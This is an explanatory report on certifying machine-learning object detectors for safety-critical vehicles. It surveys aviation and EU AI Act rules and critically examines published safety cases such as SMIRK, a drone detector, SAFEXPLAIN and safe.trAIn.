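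The matching industry standard has taken longer. A joint committee of SAE International, an engineering association, and EUROCAE, which develops European aviation standards, has worked on it since 2019. Its first publication, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), analysed why existing standards don't suit machine learning. The standard will have two numbers, ARP6983 and ED-324. In 2024 its users expected a public version by mid-2025. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming for June 2026. In late October 2026, the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

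EUROCAE has also made the title of ED-324 more modest. *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a "Process Standard for Development and Certification Approval" of products with AI. The current title uses the phrase "Development and Assurance considerations" and covers only machine learning. EUROCAE plans to publish supporting information and use cases in mid-2027, so the first applicants may have to work without them.

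Belcaid, Bonnafous and colleagues (2024) were early users of the draft, and *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* describes how they applied its main steps to a drone detector. They first defined the conditions in which the whole system must work, such as the type of area, the time of day and the size of the drones. Under the draft, developers then define a second operating domain for the learned component alone, in terms of its input. For example, "sunny to slightly cloudy" becomes a range of average image brightness, and the distance to a drone becomes the number of pixels the drone covers.

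For the braking car, this step would replace "dusk" with limits on brightness and contrast that a program can check in every image. Developers would then have a partial specification of the input, though it would not define what a pedestrian looks like. Checking images against the specification can also reveal problems in the data. Belcaid and colleagues required drones to be equally likely to appear anywhere in the image, but in 70% of their original images the drone was near the centre. They cropped and rearranged images until the drones' positions were evenly spread.

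EASA's guidance and the draft also require applicants to identify unusual conditions and either include them explicitly in training and testing or exclude them from the operating domain. Belcaid and colleagues would include a green drone against grass, and exclude distant aeroplanes, which look like drones, by not installing the system near airports. A car maker can exclude fewer conditions, since it can't keep people in grey coats off the road.

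Ordinary review can still catch mistakes in requirements like these. As written, one requirement in the drone project requires a "non missed UAV rate" below 20%, which a detector could meet only by missing more than 80% of drones. Belcaid and colleagues presumably meant the share of missed drones.

### Which detectors does the EU AI Act cover?

The EU's AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and if the law on that product requires a third-party assessment.

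*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, clarified what a safety component is. A detector counts as one if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* gives examples of both. A camera system that detects people in a robot cell and stops the robot has a safety purpose. Lane assistance may be intended for comfort, but its failure could steer the car into a collision. A detector that only sorts scratched phone cases on a production line would not count.

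The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), issued for consultation in May, include false negatives and false positives among the possible failures. This concept of failure is broader than malfunction under ISO 26262 because it includes functional insufficiencies. The pedestrian detector in the braking car is therefore a safety component by either route, even if the car maker assigns it no ASIL.

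However, being high-risk has little direct effect on most of the detectors discussed so far. The Act divides product laws into Sections A and B of its Annex I, and its detailed requirements don't apply directly to products under Section B. Instead, the Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes new rules under the law for that product. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XIII*, a law firm's annotated copy of the Act's final articles, reproduces the recital that lists the Section B laws, including the one on railways. The 2026 amendment moved machinery into Section B.

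| Detector | Section | How the high-risk requirements reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians, in a car | B | Through future vehicle rules |
| Runways, in an aircraft | B | Through future aviation rules |
| Signals, in a train | B | Through future railway rules |
| People, near a robot arm | B | Through additions to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028 |
| Obstacles, in a lift door | A | Directly, from 2 August 2028 |

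The original date for high-risk systems in general was 2 August 2026, but the amendment postponed it because standards and national authorities weren't ready. The other new date, 2 December 2027, applies to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometric identification and safety components in road traffic management. A pole-mounted pedestrian detector that controls a crossing's traffic lights could therefore have to meet the requirements earlier than the lift, while an identical detector in a car has no date.

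For machinery, whether third-party assessment is required may matter more than the date. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires outside assessment for safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. A manufacturer could argue that a YOLO model with fixed parameters no longer evolves once the robot is sold. If that argument succeeded and no other rule required an outside assessment, the detector wouldn't be high-risk, though it would be just as opaque.

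Where the requirements do apply, they resemble those in the new standards. Developers must manage risks, meet quality criteria for training and test data, keep technical documentation and monitor the product after sale. Models already on the market before the deadline are exempt until their design changes significantly. It is unclear from the amendment whether retraining on new images counts as such a change, so suppliers have a reason to leave an old detector unchanged even if a retrained one would miss fewer people.

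### Explanations, model size and failure rates

EASA's guidance is the most demanding on explainability. It distinguishes explanations for developers and accident investigators from explanations for the crew, who need to know during the flight whether to rely on an output. For a runway detector, the crew's explanation could be a box on the camera image and a warning when conditions are outside the operating domain. ISO/IEC TR 5469 treats transparency as one factor in the risk. The AI Act also addresses transparency, but helping users interpret an output is a much weaker requirement than explaining how the network produced it. None of these documents requires anyone to be able to follow the computation from pixels to box, as Rudin would want for high-stakes decisions.

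The documents also don't limit the number of parameters or set a maximum failure rate for detectors in general. Developers must choose and defend their own failure rate, and existing targets for whole systems still apply, such as aviation's one in a billion for catastrophic failures. Some product rules do set numbers for a complete function. UN Regulation No. 152, on automatic emergency braking, includes track tests in which a car approaches a dummy pedestrian crossing its path at set speeds. It applies equally to learned and programmed detectors. Such tests give a clear pass or fail, but a few runs with a dummy in good light provide little evidence about rare failures.

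### Do these frameworks close the gap?

Supporters of the newer standards can point out that detector developers now have definite tasks. Under Part 6 of ISO 26262, developers could reach full code coverage with one photograph and still have no accepted way to justify their data. Now an assessor can reject a safety case because it lacks images of wheelchair users, because the training team saw the verification images, or because nobody planned for monitoring. Safety assessment also already relied on judgement. Conventional software passes only a finite number of tests too, and engineers have never been able to calculate its failure rate from code review and full MC/DC coverage.

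Critics can reply that the reviewers of the braking formula had a specification to compare it with. They could disagree about how much testing was enough, but not about whether the car should brake at 18.9 metres. With a detector, the developers propose the property, the metric, the threshold and the dataset, and the assessor must decide whether all four are adequate. Under the same standards, one assessor may accept 95% recall because a tracker fills in missed detections, and another may insist on 99%. A supplier might then look for the more lenient assessor, especially while few assessors have experience with machine learning.

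The critics are right about the main technical problem, since a better-organised safety argument doesn't provide three million independent encounters or a definition of a pedestrian in pixels. But the new frameworks make developers write down choices they could previously leave unstated, such as how many consecutive frames the detector may miss. Assessors can challenge that limit before release, and fleet data can show afterwards if the detector exceeds it. Regulators could reduce the remaining differences between assessors by setting minimum recall figures for particular functions, distances and light conditions, measured on test images that suppliers never see.

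## What happened when engineers built safety cases for real detectors?

The newer frameworks leave developers to choose the requirements, data and tests. Borg and colleagues made these choices for SMIRK, the simulated braking system, and published the code, the images and the 34 pieces of evidence that AMLAS calls for. Outsiders can therefore check the argument in detail, and some of the evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests.

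### One pedestrian on an empty road

SMIRK's operational design domain (ODD) is deliberately ideal. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, with clear markings, green fields and the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h. The pedestrian must be upright, so the ODD excludes someone who has fallen on the road.

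When the radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to YOLOv5s, a small YOLO model with about 7.5 million parameters. If YOLOv5s finds a pedestrian, a monitor checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. A few hand-written rules then check that the result is plausible, for example that the pedestrian isn't in mid-air. SMIRK brakes only if all these checks succeed, and always at full force. It ignores any obstacle that YOLOv5s doesn't recognise as a person, because the design assumes that other systems in the car deal with animals and objects.

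This caution about braking comes from the hazard analysis. If the detector misses a pedestrian, that person is likely to die, but the driver can still brake. Needless braking can also kill, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. Borg and colleagues therefore set requirements for both hazards. The table shows four of these requirements, with results for images that the developers had not used in training.

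| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False boxes per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

(The first row understates the detector's recall, because the calculation also counts images without a pedestrian.) SMIRK also had to locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres and process at least 10 images per second. It met both requirements: its largest error was 12.8 centimetres and its longest processing time was 52 milliseconds.

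With the monitor on, SMIRK fails the last requirement in the table as written. It requires 99% of five-frame sequences to contain no more than one miss, so at most 1% can contain more. But Borg and colleagues compare SMIRK's 2.3% with a limit of 3% and conclude that it passes. They don't explain the change. Without the monitor, SMIRK would meet this requirement but produce too many false boxes.

The limits have a weak basis. The 93% comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance, and most of the other figures are adapted from earlier research. The team checked in simulation that the 93% worked for SMIRK, but did not derive it from an acceptable rate of collisions. The limit on sequences would also allow a detector to miss one pedestrian in a hundred throughout a sequence, as long as it found the others in every frame.

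### Three adults to learn from

All the images come from Pro-SiVIC, a commercial driving simulator. Eight human figures from its catalogue each went through the same 616 scenarios, crossing the road at various speeds, angles and distances or walking along it. Five plain shapes, such as cones and cubes, were the objects for which SMIRK should not brake.

Borg and colleagues used different human figures to train and test YOLOv5s. The training images showed two men and one woman. The developers tested the model on another man and woman, and engineers from a different company then verified it on a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. This separates the data much more strictly than randomly dividing images of the same figures.

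It also weakens one of the claims about the data. According to the safety case, the mixture of men, women and children is balanced because it resembles that in fatal pedestrian accidents in Sweden, with some extra women for fairness. The eight figures together do have this mixture, but the training images contain no children. The detector still found the child in 99.4% of cases within 80 metres, even with the monitor on. The simulator had only one child figure, a boy in jeans and a sweatshirt, so this result is weak evidence about children in general.

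Objects other than pedestrians caused more trouble. A camera on a real road also records bins, signs and trees, which teach a detector what to ignore, but the simulator shows only what somebody has scripted. The team found that YOLOv5s could tell pedestrians from plain shapes only after they added images of a cylinder to the training data. They consider it an open question which such objects a simulated dataset should contain.

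### The construction worker

The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and tries to reconstruct it. It learns to do this on the training images, so a large reconstruction error suggests that an image is unlike them. The team first gave it the whole camera image, but a single cone changed the error too little. They then used only the contents of the detector's box, stretched to a standard shape. This worked poorly for nearby objects, which were rare in the training data, so SMIRK doesn't use the monitor for objects closer than 10 metres.

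In the developers' own tests, the monitor seemed to do little harm. Within 80 metres, it cut false boxes from 444 to 13 and raised missed pedestrians from 173 to 193. In the independent tests, it cut false boxes from 330 to 23 but raised missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. The table covers all distances and shows which pedestrians the extra misses affected.

| Test images | Number of images | Misses, detector alone | Misses with monitor |
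|---|---|---|---|
| Businesswoman | 69,291 | 74 | 87 |
| Construction worker | 69,292 | 54 | 2,600 |
| Child | 69,301 | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Any figure touching the edge of the image | 1,031 | 165 | 226 |

The child has the most misses, but in nearly all of them the child was more than 80 metres away, outside the range in the requirements. The monitor added misses by rejecting correct detections from YOLOv5s. The construction worker accounts for 92% of these, probably because he looks unlike the three adults in the training data.

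Borg and colleagues check the requirements separately for the child, whom they call the most troublesome case, but not for the worker. All the misses the monitor added occurred within 50 metres. Each pedestrian figure appears in about 30,700 images at that range, so the monitor alone makes SMIRK miss the worker in about 8% of them. This exceeds the 7% limit for pedestrians in general, but the average of 3.2% hides it.

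In operation, the effect could be worse than 8%, because SMIRK never reverses a rejection. That policy is sensible for a cone that briefly looks like a person, but it also means that one wrong rejection by the monitor could stop SMIRK from braking for the worker at all. In the four simulated drives described below that included the worker, however, SMIRK started braking in the first possible frame.

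### What "safe" means in the title

To test the whole system, the team varied six properties, including the pedestrian's appearance and the car's speed, which gave 2,430 possible combinations. They chose 25 scenarios with pedestrians, intended to include every pair of values at least once, and 13 with plain shapes. They ran each of the 38 scenarios once as planned and once with small random changes.

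SMIRK braked for every pedestrian and for none of the shapes, but it still hit two of the 25 pedestrians in the planned runs. One ran towards the car from 20 metres away while the car was travelling at 58 km/h, and SMIRK barely slowed the car before the collision. A perfect detector would not have prevented this, because there was too little distance left to stop.

The 50 runs with pedestrians were 25 scenarios and 25 near-copies, which the team chose for variety rather than at random. The 3/n rule would put the rate of failures to brake below 6% if the runs were independent random encounters, but they weren't, so they don't support even that bound. The large image tests add evidence about single frames, but most of those frames are close together in the same simulated walks, so they aren't independent either.

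*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* therefore uses "safe" in a narrow sense. Borg and colleagues claim to have enough evidence that the learned component meets its safety requirements in a simulator, under the stated conditions. They do not claim an integrity level or a certificate, and they warn that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. They also acknowledge that every simulated pedestrian has the same radar signature and every shape has one simple signature, so tracking objects by radar may be easier than it would be on a road. Deliberate attacks are outside the scope.

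The published case is still valuable because it shows that people can review much of the work around a detector in the traditional way. For the two main specifications, the team used a formal inspection, in which reviewers look for problems separately and then compare lists. They can use the overlap to estimate how many problems remain. If one reviewer finds 20 problems and another finds 15, with 10 in common, the estimated total is 20 × 15/10 = 30. Together they have found 25, so about five probably remain. The team had no comparable way to review the detector's 7.5 million parameters.

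### A drone detector with "Certified" in its title

Belcaid and colleagues, at the French company CS Group and two research institutes, worked on an industrial system that protects sensitive sites from drones. Its radar scans up to 5 kilometres but is poor at classifying small objects, so a camera has to confirm, at up to 800 metres, whether an object is a drone.

Belcaid and colleagues divided the protected area into three zones. The detector must classify at least 90% of objects correctly in the two nearer zones and 80% in the farthest. It must keep false alarms and missed drones below 20% each and respond within 50 milliseconds. These limits are far looser than aviation's usual targets, and the team does not link them to a risk classification or an integrity level. The team followed aviation guidance voluntarily, to make a ground-based system more reliable.

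The engineers compared YOLOv3 with the two-stage Faster R-CNN. Accuracy was similar, but Faster R-CNN was too slow, so they chose the small version of YOLOv3. A distant drone covers very few pixels, and shrinking the camera's 1920-by-1080 image to the detector's input size of 640 by 640 would make it smaller still. For the farthest zone, they cut the image into eight full-resolution tiles, which overlap so that a drone on the border between two tiles doesn't appear only in part. For the nearer zones, three larger tiles are enough, and the program shrinks each one.

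The hardest conflict was between speed and traceability. The team used Darknet, an open-source program that turns a description of the network into code. Its C code for CPUs closely follows that description, so a reviewer can match each layer to the code that runs it. But the code was too slow, even after the team switched from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic, which halved the time for one layer.

A graphics processor ran the same layer in about a fourteenth of the time. The network took 20 milliseconds with a form of convolution that needs less computation, and 15 milliseconds with 16-bit numbers. But this version relied on cuBLAS, a library from the chip maker NVIDIA whose source code reviewers cannot inspect, so Belcaid and colleagues wrote their own matrix multiplication. It is slower than NVIDIA's, but they report that it still meets the 50-millisecond limit.

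That conclusion needs more explanation than they give. They describe 20 milliseconds as the time for one tile, and they found no benefit from processing tiles in batches. Processing eight tiles one after another would take 160 milliseconds, or 120 at the faster setting. Unless the system can skip some tiles, it would exceed the limit in the farthest zone.

A reviewer can trace the network's layers into the team's code as far as NVIDIA's drivers, but no further. As with other detectors, the reviewer cannot trace the requirements to particular parameters.

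Belcaid and colleagues describe a "partial process" based on a draft of the aviation standard ED-324/ARP6983, and they don't report that any authority certified the detector. They publish requirements and timings but no measured detection rate, so readers can't tell whether the detector meets its accuracy targets. They leave monitoring and the detection of unsuitable conditions to future work. They note that an independent check without machine learning is hard to find because the task depends heavily on images.

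### SAFEXPLAIN and the driverless trains

SAFEXPLAIN, an EU project that ran from October 2022 to September 2025, was more ambitious. Its page on a European AI platform, AIODP's *SAFEXPLAIN*, promised "certified and economically viable solutions" for cars, trains and satellites. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center coordinated the work, and the partners included exida, a functional safety company.

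According to AIKO, the partner responsible for the space case, the car had to identify and avoid pedestrians, the train to detect obstacles on the rails, and the spacecraft to navigate autonomously. AIODP's *Moving from automated trains to autonomous trains* (2023) explains that the railway detector also had to find people in the way of the train's doors.

The project did not rely on making the network itself readable. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, the official account of the first 18 months, describes designs for three roles of increasing responsibility. The network can supply extra information, intervene in managing safety, or carry out the safety function itself. Separate components estimate whether a prediction deserves trust, and they look for different causes of error:

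- The image differs from the training data, for example because a dog appears in front of a system trained only on people.
- The image looks familiar, but the model is still unreliable on it.
- The image contains too little information, for example because two objects overlap.

Distinguishing these causes is useful because they need different remedies. More training images might solve the dog problem, but no amount of training will enable a detector to detect a person completely hidden behind another object.

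By the end of that period, the partners had moved the three applications onto NVIDIA's Orin computer. In June 2025 they presented what HiPEAC's *Making certifiable AI a reality for critical systems* (2025) calls "toy examples" from the three fields, and insideHPC's *BSC’s SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025) announced full demonstrators for September. The car demonstrator runs in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. SAFEXPLAIN's *DS3.1 Automotive Safety Demonstration* (2025) describes one program that detects lanes and objects, another that applies written rules for braking, and a third that checks for poor perception. At the same time, exida released its *Scenarios catalogue and Triggering Condition* (2025), which lists situations for testing all three applications. Other developers can reuse it with a different detector.

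CORDIS also reports that "relevant entities" had assessed the project's safety lifecycle positively. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center had planned reviews by exida's certification experts and an independent assessor. A favourable review of a development process would help a supplier prepare for certification, but it does not certify a detector or the car or train that uses it.

The German project safe.trAIn, which ended in March 2025, focused on a driverless regional train. Such a train needs obstacle detection because it has no driver to watch the track (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025, *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*). The project's slides, safe.trAIn (2025), compare two lists that are difficult to connect. One contains safety functions with integrity levels, which are the same whether or not a system uses AI. The other contains machine learning measurements, such as accuracy and its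 thresholds. In the slides, the project asks whether these measurements are evidence and, if so, of what. It concludes that the standards contain no generally accepted method for AI that must meet a safety integrity level (SIL).

*Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug (safe.trAIn)* describes SafAIre, a common test service from the project that runs a supplier's model on standard test data, simulates faults and produces a tamper-proof report. The developers tried it with models such as YOLOv7. Such a service could stop suppliers from choosing only favourable tests, but someone would still have to decide what level of recall is good enough for a train.

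TÜV Rheinland, whose companies carry out technical inspections and certification, took part as a funded partner. Its final report, *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht* (Röhrig, 2025), is a research report, not an approval, though readers can easily confuse the two when a certification company's name is on the project.

### Approvals of whole systems

Authorities have approved products that contain learned detectors, but each approval covers a specific product for a stated use. For example, many cars on sale use neural networks to interpret camera images for emergency braking, but a car's type approval does not certify its network for use in another vehicle.

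In April 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised GI Genius, which uses machine learning to mark possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. The main evidence was a randomised trial, so the regulator could judge the benefit without anyone tracing the model's parameters to requirements. Doctors using the device found precancerous growths or cancers in about 55% of patients, compared with just over 40% without it.

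This route was open because a doctor examines every spot the device marks and also looks at the rest of the image, so the doctor might still find a polyp that the device misses. Polyps are also common enough that a trial could measure the benefit in hundreds of patients. A trial of automatic braking would need far more participants, because few drivers hit a pedestrian in any given year.

An assessor may certify a component, such as a processor, an operating system or a software library, for use up to a certain integrity level. A supplier can then truthfully advertise a detector that runs on certified parts. These certificates are evidence that the computer will carry out the network's arithmetic correctly, but not that the network will detect pedestrians.

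### Four cases compared

The table compares three of the projects with the runway detector by Durand and colleagues, which has the most explicit risk analysis of the vision-based landing cases. All four are research demonstrations or development projects, and none has a reported approval.

| | SMIRK | Drone surveillance | SAFEXPLAIN car | Runway detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | YOLOv5s, 7.5 million parameters | Modified small YOLOv3 | Learned lane and object detection | Two-stage network |
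| Conditions | Empty country road, clear day, at most one upright person | Drones 0.5 to 1 m across, up to 800 m away, sunny to slightly cloudy | Simulated driving scenarios | Approaches described by distance and angle |
| Integrity level | None claimed | None claimed | Project designs for several levels | Level C for a missed runway, as an illustration |
| Main evidence | 208,884 independent test images, 76 simulated runs | Analysis of the dataset, processing times | Simulated runs with a monitor | Failure rate estimated from simulation |
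| Explanations or proofs | Neither | Neither | Live display of detections and warnings | Neither, detector treated as a black box |
| Left unargued | Real roads, origin of the limits, construction worker | Measured accuracy, unsuitable conditions, NVIDIA's drivers | Performance on real roads | Weather, runway surface and lighting |

Borg and colleagues used testing and no formal proofs, because they consider formal methods too immature for a network as complex as YOLOv5. The proofs by Cohen and colleagues concern a much smaller runway network. SMIRK's detector also provides no explanations for its outputs, though the team preferred simple measures that an assessor could understand. For example, they selected the final model by average precision at a single IoU level, rather than by YOLOv5's default formula, which gives 90% of the weight to an average over ten levels.

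### Where the work went

None of the teams tried to interpret individual parameters. Neither Borg and colleagues nor Belcaid and colleagues report how many hours they spent, but both describe the data as a major task. Belcaid and colleagues more than tripled their dataset when they rebalanced it. The added images gave the detector a better variety of positions but came from no new flights, and they acknowledge that several images of one intrusion are not independent.

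The SMIRK team also spent a lot of time agreeing on what counted as an error. In one image, the detector found a pedestrian, but the result counted as a false positive because the IoU was only 0.3. A single stray pixel had probably made the true box much too large. Braking for that person would have been right, so the team used "false positive" only for errors in the detector's boxes and "ghost braking" for needless braking by the car.

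The SMIRK team also faced legal and financial obstacles. Its industrial partners were very reluctant to be named in anything that might imply liability, so the team removed most of the information about which partner had contributed what, an awkward compromise in a safety case. The team also struggled to find anyone willing to store the 185 gigabytes of images permanently. A later assessor could regenerate the images from the team's scripts, but would need access to the simulator.

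Extending the ODD would mean repeating much of this work. Suppose SMIRK's developers wanted to allow a second pedestrian. Their data requirements allow only one person per image, and their scoring assumes at most one true box. The rule that a rejection is permanent also relies on the scene containing only one object. They would have to change all three, collect new images and repeat the tests, even if they left YOLOv5s unchanged.
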